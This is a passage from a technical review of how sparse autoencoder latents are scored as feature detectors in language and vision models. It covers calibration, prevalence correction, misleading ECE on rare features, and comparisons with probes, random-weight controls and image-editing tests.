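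*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later found the same thing in text classifiers. One latent's strongest activations concerned nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seemed to concern international conflict in general. Another latent responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle.

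These checks measure only precision, so they don't cover inputs where a latent doesn't fire. Bricken and colleagues note that the Arabic latent often failed to fire on the prefix "al-", and another latent fired there instead.

### Turning activations into probabilities

To turn a latent's activation into a probability, a researcher needs labeled inputs that weren't used to choose the latent. The simplest method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve to them. In the notation of *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), a score s becomes

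p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B))

The fit usually chooses A and B to minimize log loss. A negative A keeps the ranking, and a positive one reverses it.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the activation rises. It starts with the observed share of inputs with the feature at each activation. Wherever a higher activation has a lower share than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both the combined share, and it repeats this until no such reversals are left. On the ten-input example, the two methods give:

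| Activation | Inputs | Share with the feature | Logistic fit | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 6 | 1/6 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The logistic fit keeps the AUROC at 0.8125. Isotonic regression raises it to 0.833 by turning a wrongly ranked pair, the inputs at 0.9 and 0.4, into a tie. Merging activations this way can never lower AUROC on the data used for the fit, but it can on new data, where their original order may have been correct. Isotonic regression also gives a probability of 1 to all activations of 2.1 or more based on two inputs, so a single test input in that range without the feature would make the log loss infinite. It therefore needs much more data than a logistic fit, but it can fit any increasing curve.

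Both methods give the same probability to every input on which the latent is silent, because its activation there is always zero. With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f, the right value is

P(feature | silent) = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose a latent has 60% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% for a feature with a prevalence of 1%. An input on which the latent is silent then has a 0.4% probability of containing the feature. Adding up this probability over many silent inputs gives the right number of missed occurrences, which are 40% of all occurrences. But it doesn't help anyone find them, because every silent input gets the same probability.

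Inputs on which the latent is inactive can also distort a logistic fit, because the fitted log-odds must change by the same amount for every unit of activation. When the Arabic latent is inactive, the probability that the feature is present is less than 0.13%, so the log-odds are below −6.6. When the latent is barely active, the log-odds are −1.1, and they rise by about 5 more, to 3.9, for activations above 5. No straight line fits both the jump at zero and the slower rise that follows. A simple remedy is to fit the curve only to inputs on which the latent is active, and to assign inactive inputs a probability equal to the observed share of them that have the feature.

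### Correcting for prevalence

A calibrated probability is correct only at the prevalence of the data used to fit it. Researchers often fit on balanced data because the feature is rare, so they have to adjust the result before using it. If π is the prevalence in the fitting data and q is the prevalence in use, then

new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] / [π/(1 − π)]

A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. On balanced data, π/(1 − π) is 1, and at a prevalence of 1%, q/(1 − q) is 1/99. The new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 8.3%. In the ten-input example, with a hundred copies of each input that lacks the feature, the same formula turns the probability of 3/4 for a firing into 3/103, which matches the precision found earlier.

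The correction doesn't change the ranking. Tasche compares it with a cruder method that multiplies every probability by the ratio of the new prevalence to the old one. The cruder method would turn 0.9 into 0.018, while the correction gives 0.083. It can also give probabilities above 1 if the feature becomes more common. For instance, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 50% would turn 0.3 into 1.5.

The formula assumes label shift, in which the prevalence changes but inputs with the feature still look the same as a group, and so do inputs without it. The Arabic latent's weakest firings were right 25% of the time when 0.13% of tokens were Arabic. Under label shift, they would be right about 97% of the time in a corpus where 10% of tokens were Arabic. This figure would be too high if the new corpus also contained more text in a related script on which the latent wrongly fires.

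Averaging the corrected probabilities over the new inputs partly checks the correction without labels. Under label shift, the average should equal q, the assumed prevalence. If it doesn't, the original probabilities were wrong, the assumed prevalence was wrong, or the inputs changed in some other way.

### Why the error looks small for rare features

ECE and the Brier score average over all inputs, and when a feature is rare, almost all inputs are easy negatives. A detector that always outputs 0 for a feature with a prevalence of 0.1% has an ECE of only 0.001.

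For such a feature, the latent above with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate is right in about 9% of its firings. If a researcher treats each firing as a probability of 1 and silence as 0, both ECE and the Brier score equal the error rate. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a study of how well language models judge factual claims, notes this for one of the methods it tests. The error rate here is 1%, and an ECE of 0.01 would usually count as excellent, even though about 91% of the cases given a probability of 1 are wrong.

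Computing the gap among firings alone gives 0.91, which reveals the problem. Comparing the latent's Brier score with that of a constant prediction also reveals it, because always predicting the prevalence would score 0.001, ten times better than the latent's 0.01.

Errors in small probabilities can also matter. If a feature is present in 0.01% of silent inputs and the detector gives every silent input a probability of 1%, ECE rises by only about 0.01. But adding these probabilities over a million silent inputs gives an estimate of 10,000 missed occurrences when there are only 100.

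### OpenAI's one-latent probes

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used log loss to score latents directly in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a logistic curve to every latent in turn and recorded the lowest log loss. The curve used the latent's pre-activation, so inputs on which the latent was inactive could still get different probabilities. The score therefore reflects the information in the encoder's projection rather than in the latent's output.

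Log loss can distinguish between latents that have the same AUROC. On a balanced task, suppose one latent fires on half the inputs with the feature and none of those without it, while another fires on 75% of inputs with the feature and 25% of those without it. If each latent takes only two values, both have an AUROC of 0.75. After fitting a probability to each value, the first has a log loss of 0.48 and the second 0.56, because the first latent's fitted probability is 1 on the quarter of inputs where it fires.

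The scores generally improved as the autoencoders grew. TopK latents usually did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than single coordinates of the activation vector. As k increased, the scores first improved and then got worse. Gao and colleagues caution that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

However, the differences in these results mostly reflect how well the latents separate the classes, not how well calibrated they are, because fitting a curve to each latent removes much of its calibration error before the log loss is computed. Choosing the best of many latents also favors larger dictionaries somewhat, unless the comparison uses new data.

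### Measurements on probes

Most recent measurements of calibration concern supervised probes, which output probabilities. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four language models to separate correct medical answers from incorrect ones. The average AUROC on textbook-style text was 0.775, but the average ECE across the models and four writing styles was 0.341. One likely reason for the high ECE is that each probe was trained on only about 800 examples in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a linear classifier can fit its training data almost perfectly and become overconfident.

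Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues attribute the weaker result to overfitting, which is plausible because they fitted both methods to only about 100 examples. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still had an ECE above 0.05, a common cutoff for good calibration. That cutoff is too strict for such small samples, because even a perfectly calibrated detector would have an expected ECE of roughly 0.1 on 100 examples spread evenly over ten bins. Much of the remaining 0.135 may therefore be sampling error, although the original 0.341 is far too large to explain that way.

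Calibration also seemed less stable than ranking in these tests. Moving from textbook text to the other three styles lowered AUROC by 0.095 on average, but one model's best cutoff for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles.

Two confidence scores can rank answers about equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of a language model trained to forecast events with a probe that predicted whether the model's answer would prove correct. Their AUROCs were 0.756 and 0.758, but the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093 and the probe 0.044. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. Probes that used attention to combine tokens ranked answers well but were overconfident, while probes based on the covariance of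 the activations ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated.

Sarfati and colleagues found that the method that ranked best on mathematics problems was not always the best calibrated. For a model trained to state its confidence accurately, a probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative. But the model's stated confidence had a lower ECE after isotonic regression, 0.125 compared with the probe's 0.143.

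The prevalence correction changes how to read the calibration results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes for detecting conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. On most datasets, the probes' probabilities were too low. But half of the test examples were high-stakes, and McKenzie and colleagues had removed the ambiguous ones. Suppose that in such a test, 90% of the inputs a probe scores at 0.7 are high-stakes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, about 8% of the inputs with that score would be, and 0.7 would be much too high. Because the probes were poorly calibrated, McKenzie and colleagues sent the examples closest to the median score, rather than those closest to 0.5, to a classifier that uses more compute.

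Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used probes to estimate the confidence of language models that grade answers. The probes were conservative, which made them less accurate on easier datasets.

Low calibration error can also accompany weak ranking. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tests language models that answer questions about another model's activations. When confidence was estimated from the log-probability of the answer, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest ECE among four models, 0.037, but also the lowest AUROC, 0.666. With the same method, Gemma-3-27B had an AUROC of 0.905 and an ECE of 0.151. *Truth in Contrast* interprets ECE alongside the Brier score and AUROC for this reason.

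### Measurements on single latents

Few published studies measure whether individual latents are calibrated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each latent in SynthSAEBench as a yes-or-no classifier, which doesn't require a probability. Vafaii and colleagues didn't report calibration for BeFOND.

Some papers that mention both sparse autoencoders and calibration measure the calibration of the language model rather than that of the latents. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) removes latents one at a time and measures how this changes the ECE of the language model's answers. A latent could improve the model's calibration without being a calibrated detector of any feature.

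*Concept-SAE* (2025) interprets the score for each concept as the probability that a vision model represents that concept, and uses the entropy of the scores to gauge their reliability. Entropy is low whenever the scores are close to 0 or 1, whether or not they are correct, so a detector that output 0.99 for every input would look reliable even if the concept were present in only half of them.

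## Whether a high score shows that a latent represents the feature

A latent can rank inputs perfectly, fire at the right times and give calibrated probabilities without representing the feature named in the labels. These scores only compare the latent with the labels, so a latent for something that usually accompanies the feature can do well on all of them. Some researchers treat detection scores as a guide to the quality of an autoencoder, while others think a high score shows only that the latent predicts the label. To show that a latent responds to the feature itself, a researcher has to change only the feature and see whether the latent responds. Showing that the network uses the latent's direction requires changing the latent and checking whether the output changes.

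### A failure detector that detects keys

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the latent that best predicted GPT-2 small's failures turned out to detect a phrase. In each of 300 prompts, one person hands something to another, and the model had to complete the prompt with the recipient's name. It got 61 wrong. The latent fired on 42 of these failures and on only 3 of the 239 successes. These counts give an AUROC of about 0.84 by the formula for ties, and the study reports 0.839.

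The latent was responding to "the keys", the object handed over in 45 of the prompts, and the model failed on 42 of those. As a detector of that phrase, the latent would have an AUROC close to 1. Its AUROC of 0.839 for failure is correct, but it doesn't show that a different label fits much better. The latent's automatic description was also misleading. It mentioned cryptographic keys, but the keys in these prompts are ones that people hand to each other. The description still had an average quality score of 96 out of 100.

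The researchers then set the latent to zero on the 45 prompts. If its firing had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This rules out the simplest causal explanation, but the cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several latents acting together.

A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, and one trained on the 100 most predictive latents reached 0.927. The single latent did worse mainly because a detector of "the keys" can't find the 19 failures on other prompts. Using the top five or ten latents was no better than using one, probably because they all tracked the same phrase. When the researchers generated prompts with five different random seeds, this latent ranked first only once. The overlap between latents makes that less worrying, as the ones that replaced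 it had been almost as predictive in the original run.

### Descriptions and labels in AxBench

*AxBench* compares latents with simpler detectors on 500 concepts, using two layers from each of two sizes of Gemma-2. The concepts come from automatic descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, so each concept has its own latent. The benchmark tests how well that latent detects the concept. The researchers also chose latents a second way, by computing every latent's AUROC on 144 labeled training texts and keeping the one with the highest score.

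The table gives average AUROCs on separate test texts, so selection bias doesn't inflate them. It also gives a steering score from 0 to 2, which measures how well each method makes the model write about the concept while still following instructions fluently.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the classes' average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Supervised probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
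| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen by labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Both rows for latents use the same dictionaries, so the difference of 0.22 comes from how the researchers paired latents with concepts. They attribute the low score of 0.695 partly to the descriptions, which tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Pooling may also have contributed. The researchers describe it as a maximum over tokens in one place and a mean in another, and a mean would lower the scores of latents that fire on only a word or two.

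The 0.917 is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain a concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary texts that don't, so a latent that responded to GPT-4o-mini's style could have been selected without detecting the concept. The test set partly guards against this by including harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense. But a classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the latents, which means that much of the test doesn't require an abstract representation of the concept.

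Better detection also didn't lead to better steering. Choosing latents by labels raised their AUROC considerably but slightly lowered their steering score. The supervised probe was one of the best detectors, but it steered worse than either kind of latent. A direction that separates texts well may not be the one the model uses to produce them.

### Supervised baselines on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents help a researcher who already has labels. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes. They compared these classifiers with five kinds trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

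For each dataset, "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" picked the classifier with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, once with latent-based classifiers among the options and once without them. Choosing on validation data avoids giving latents credit for lucky test scores. With plenty of balanced data, a latent-based classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including such classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

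Latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain information about the label that the activations lack. They might still make the relevant information easier to find when the training data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with as few as two training examples, with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and with up to half the labels flipped. Latents had no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression generally did better.

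These results are strong evidence against using current autoencoders to classify known concepts. They are weaker evidence about whether a particular latent represents a feature. A perfect latent would have an AUROC of 1, and a probe on the raw activations could at best match it, so the results suggest that few of the 113 labels had such a latent. But a label like "appeared on the front page" may not correspond to any single feature in the model.

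### Random directions

A latent's score can also be compared with scores from an autoencoder that has learned less. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers kept either the encoder's or the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. They measured how accurately the single most useful latent could classify texts by properties such as sentiment and language. At an L0 of 225, accuracy was 0.70 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, 0.70 with random decoder directions and 0.65 with random encoder directions. Guessing would give 0.50.

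The random encoder is the better control for detection, because a latent's encoder direction largely determines when it fires. The random encoder achieved three quarters of the ordinary autoencoder's improvement over guessing. The best of 73,728 random directions will separate the classes somewhat even on new texts, so this result doesn't require overfitting. An accuracy of 0.65 on these tasks is therefore no evidence that an autoencoder has learned the feature.

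The other baselines are weaker controls. With a random decoder, the encoder can still learn when to fire. The researchers also tried a looser version in which each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at or above 0.8. This version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on several tests, but it leaves considerable room for learning. A direction that started perpendicular to a feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

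### Untrained networks

The network itself can also be random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described the latents and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens made a latent fire. On the largest model, the AUROC of these judgments was about the same for the trained and random networks. The AUROC was close to chance when they replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise.

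This AUROC measures how well a description predicts when a latent fires, so it doesn't show how well the latent detects a labeled feature. But the result suggests a problem for labels that depend on individual words. A word's identity can persist through many layers of random weights, and an autoencoder can then learn a latent for it, so a high AUROC for such a label may reflect only what was in the input. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

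To test whether a latent shows something the network has learned, a researcher should therefore compute the same AUROC for an untrained copy of the network. The comparison will probably be most informative for features that require computation. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

### Predicting errors without controlling them

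*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* used classifiers to predict multiple-choice errors, each from 100 latents in one of two Gemma 3 models. The average AUROC was 0.775 with latents selected by an adaptation of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false statements, and 0.761 with random latents. Such a small difference means that information about errors is spread across many latents, so a good score is weak evidence about the particular latents selected.

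The researchers also checked whether latents responded to superficial properties, namely the letter of the correct answer, the prompt's format, the order of the answers and the topic of the text. They ranked latents on each property and rejected any in the top 20% on at least one. Of the 711 HalluSAE latents that their classifiers used, 95.5% failed this test in every setting where they appeared. However, the test is strict, since about 59% of all latents would fail it in a single setting if the four rankings were unrelated.

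The researchers intervened on a separate group of 55 latents that had passed this and several other tests. They changed one latent at a time and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. Changing the selected latents on the question or the answer options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random latents. Changing the selected latents also corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random latents. At the last token of the prompt, however, changing the selected latents moved the margin less than changing random ones.

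The selected latents therefore influenced the answers somewhat, but not usefully. In 41,280 interventions on questions and options, they corrected 35 wrong answers and spoiled 36 right ones. Strengthening an intervention didn't reliably increase its effect, and the direction of the effect often changed when the researchers reworded a prompt or reordered its answers. The HalluSAE latents moved the margin much more, by 1.76 on average at the last token, without a detectable increase in corrections. However, the two sets of latents weren't similar, since the HalluSAE latents fired on a median of 58% of inputs and the selected latents on about 0.13%.

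### How well probing scores track known features

Chanin's audit from May 2026 tested the main scores in SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for autoencoders. The most relevant one is sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a small number of latents and measures its accuracy. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and compared their probing accuracy with two measures of quality. One is the average similarity between the learned and true directions, and the other is the F1 of the latents' firings. The table shows rank correlations for features that were common enough for the autoencoders to have room for them:

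| Latents in the classifier | Correlation with direction quality | Correlation with F1 of firings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |

The correlations of 0.70 and 0.76 are good evidence that detection scores track the quality of a dictionary. For features too rare for the autoencoders to represent individually, the correlation between detection score and direction quality was close to zero with one latent, as it should be.

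The correlation with F1 is weaker because the classifier learns its own threshold, which has the same effect as the refitting described earlier. Sparse probing therefore doesn't penalize a latent for weak false firings, and it can't replace a test of the latent's own threshold.

Probing accuracy also stops improving before the autoencoders do. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder reached a probing accuracy above 0.99, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probing tasks used balanced classes, which makes high accuracy easier to reach than on rare features.

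Chanin also measured how much scores vary between runs of the same test on the same autoencoder. With the original five datasets and one latent, a difference between two single runs has to exceed about 0.035 to be reliable. A newer version with 113 datasets lowers this threshold to about 0.004. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the gaps in single-latent accuracy between ordinary and partly random autoencoders ranged from 0.001 to 0.07. The paper's main comparisons used the original test and one run per setting, so many of the smaller gaps could be noise. Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on 113 datasets, so the 0.004 threshold applies to their results. BeFOND's accuracy lead of 0.003 at 16,384 latents could therefore be noise, but its lead of 0.015 at 524,288 latents is too large to be.

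Similar autoencoders are even harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. On the original one-latent test, a different variant scored highest with each seed.

Tests that change latents aren't necessarily more reliable. One SAEBench test trains a classifier on data where two properties always occur together, then removes the latents for the unwanted property and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. Chanin included an ideal autoencoder, with the true directions and exactly correct firings, and it scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

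### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the scores themselves by changing the labels. Its missing-labels test removes about half the positive labels at random, and its extra-labels test adds false ones. A good score should fall noticeably in both cases. AUROC failed, and only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and a measure of overlap closely related to F1.

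The reason is easiest to see with a perfect latent for a feature whose prevalence is 1%:

| Labels | AUROC | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the positive labels removed | 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Positive labels doubled with random false ones | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

When a feature is rare, marking half of its positive examples as negative hardly changes AUROC, because the mislabeled examples are a small fraction of all the negatives. A latent can therefore score well on a label that is much too narrow. For instance, if dogs and cats are equally rare, a latent that fires on both will have almost the same AUROC for "dog" as for "dog or cat". This is probably one reason that INVERT, which searches for the label with the highest AUROC, tends to produce narrow descriptions.

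This weakness matters most to someone who has a latent and wants to know what it represents. The label "dog" can get a high AUROC even though it's incomplete. Reporting precision at the feature's natural prevalence would reveal the problem, because half the latent's firings would be on cats. Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a score that passes them could still be misleading in other ways.

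### Changing one attribute of an image

None of these label tests can separate a feature from something that always accompanies it. If every duck in a set of photographs is on water, a latent for water will look like a good duck detector. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, addressed this by editing images. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain belly into a striped one, while keeping its pose and background. In photographs of everyday scenes, they removed all instances of one object.

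They first matched latents to labels by F1, using either the best single latent or a group of up to three that together covered the label. They then counted how often the matched latents switched on when an attribute appeared and off when it disappeared, and subtracted the changes in the wrong direction. An untrained autoencoder scored close to zero on this test. Its F1 in the matching step was lower than that of trained autoencoders but rose with dictionary size, because a larger dictionary contains more chance matches.

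Autoencoders that matched the labels better often responded better to the edits, but not always. On the bird images, TopK autoencoders matched the labels better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, while their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, autoencoders with better single-latent matches tended to respond worse. Some latents in large dictionaries therefore seem to match a label because they respond to other properties of the images.

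The editing test counts only whether a latent fires, so a latent whose value dropped from 3 to 0.1 when an object disappeared would count as not responding. The image generator might also change more than the intended attribute, but Klotz and colleagues checked the edited images by hand and found that latents matched to the other attributes stayed stable. The test shows whether a latent responds to a feature in the input, but it can't show whether the network uses that latent.

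### The case for detection scores

A latent that is supposed to represent a feature by itself must still detect that feature, and testing this takes much less work than editing images or changing latents one at a time. Detection scores are therefore useful for choosing which latents to examine further. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, latents that passed the screening influenced answers more than random ones when changed on questions and options, although the effect was small.

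Good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder's latents detect the features. In another experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, most of them rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. Testing detection of each feature separately would probably have revealed how many were missing.

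Defenders of autoencoders also argue that comparisons with supervised probes overlook the main purpose of autoencoders, which is to suggest new concepts. A probe needs labels for a concept that someone has already thought of. *AxBench* acknowledges this difference but adds that supervised methods can easily take on new concepts once someone has named them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an autoencoder could also detect spurious correlations and dataset mistakes, two tasks that researchers had proposed for latents.

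The GPT-2 study is a small example of such a discovery. Earlier research had treated the objects in these prompts as interchangeable, and the researchers hadn't planned to compare them. A classifier on the raw activations predicted failure better than the latent did, but it didn't point to a particular word. The latent led the researchers to "the keys", and they could then check the effect without the autoencoder by counting failures for each object. Across the five sets of prompts, the model failed on 75% to 93% of those that mentioned keys.
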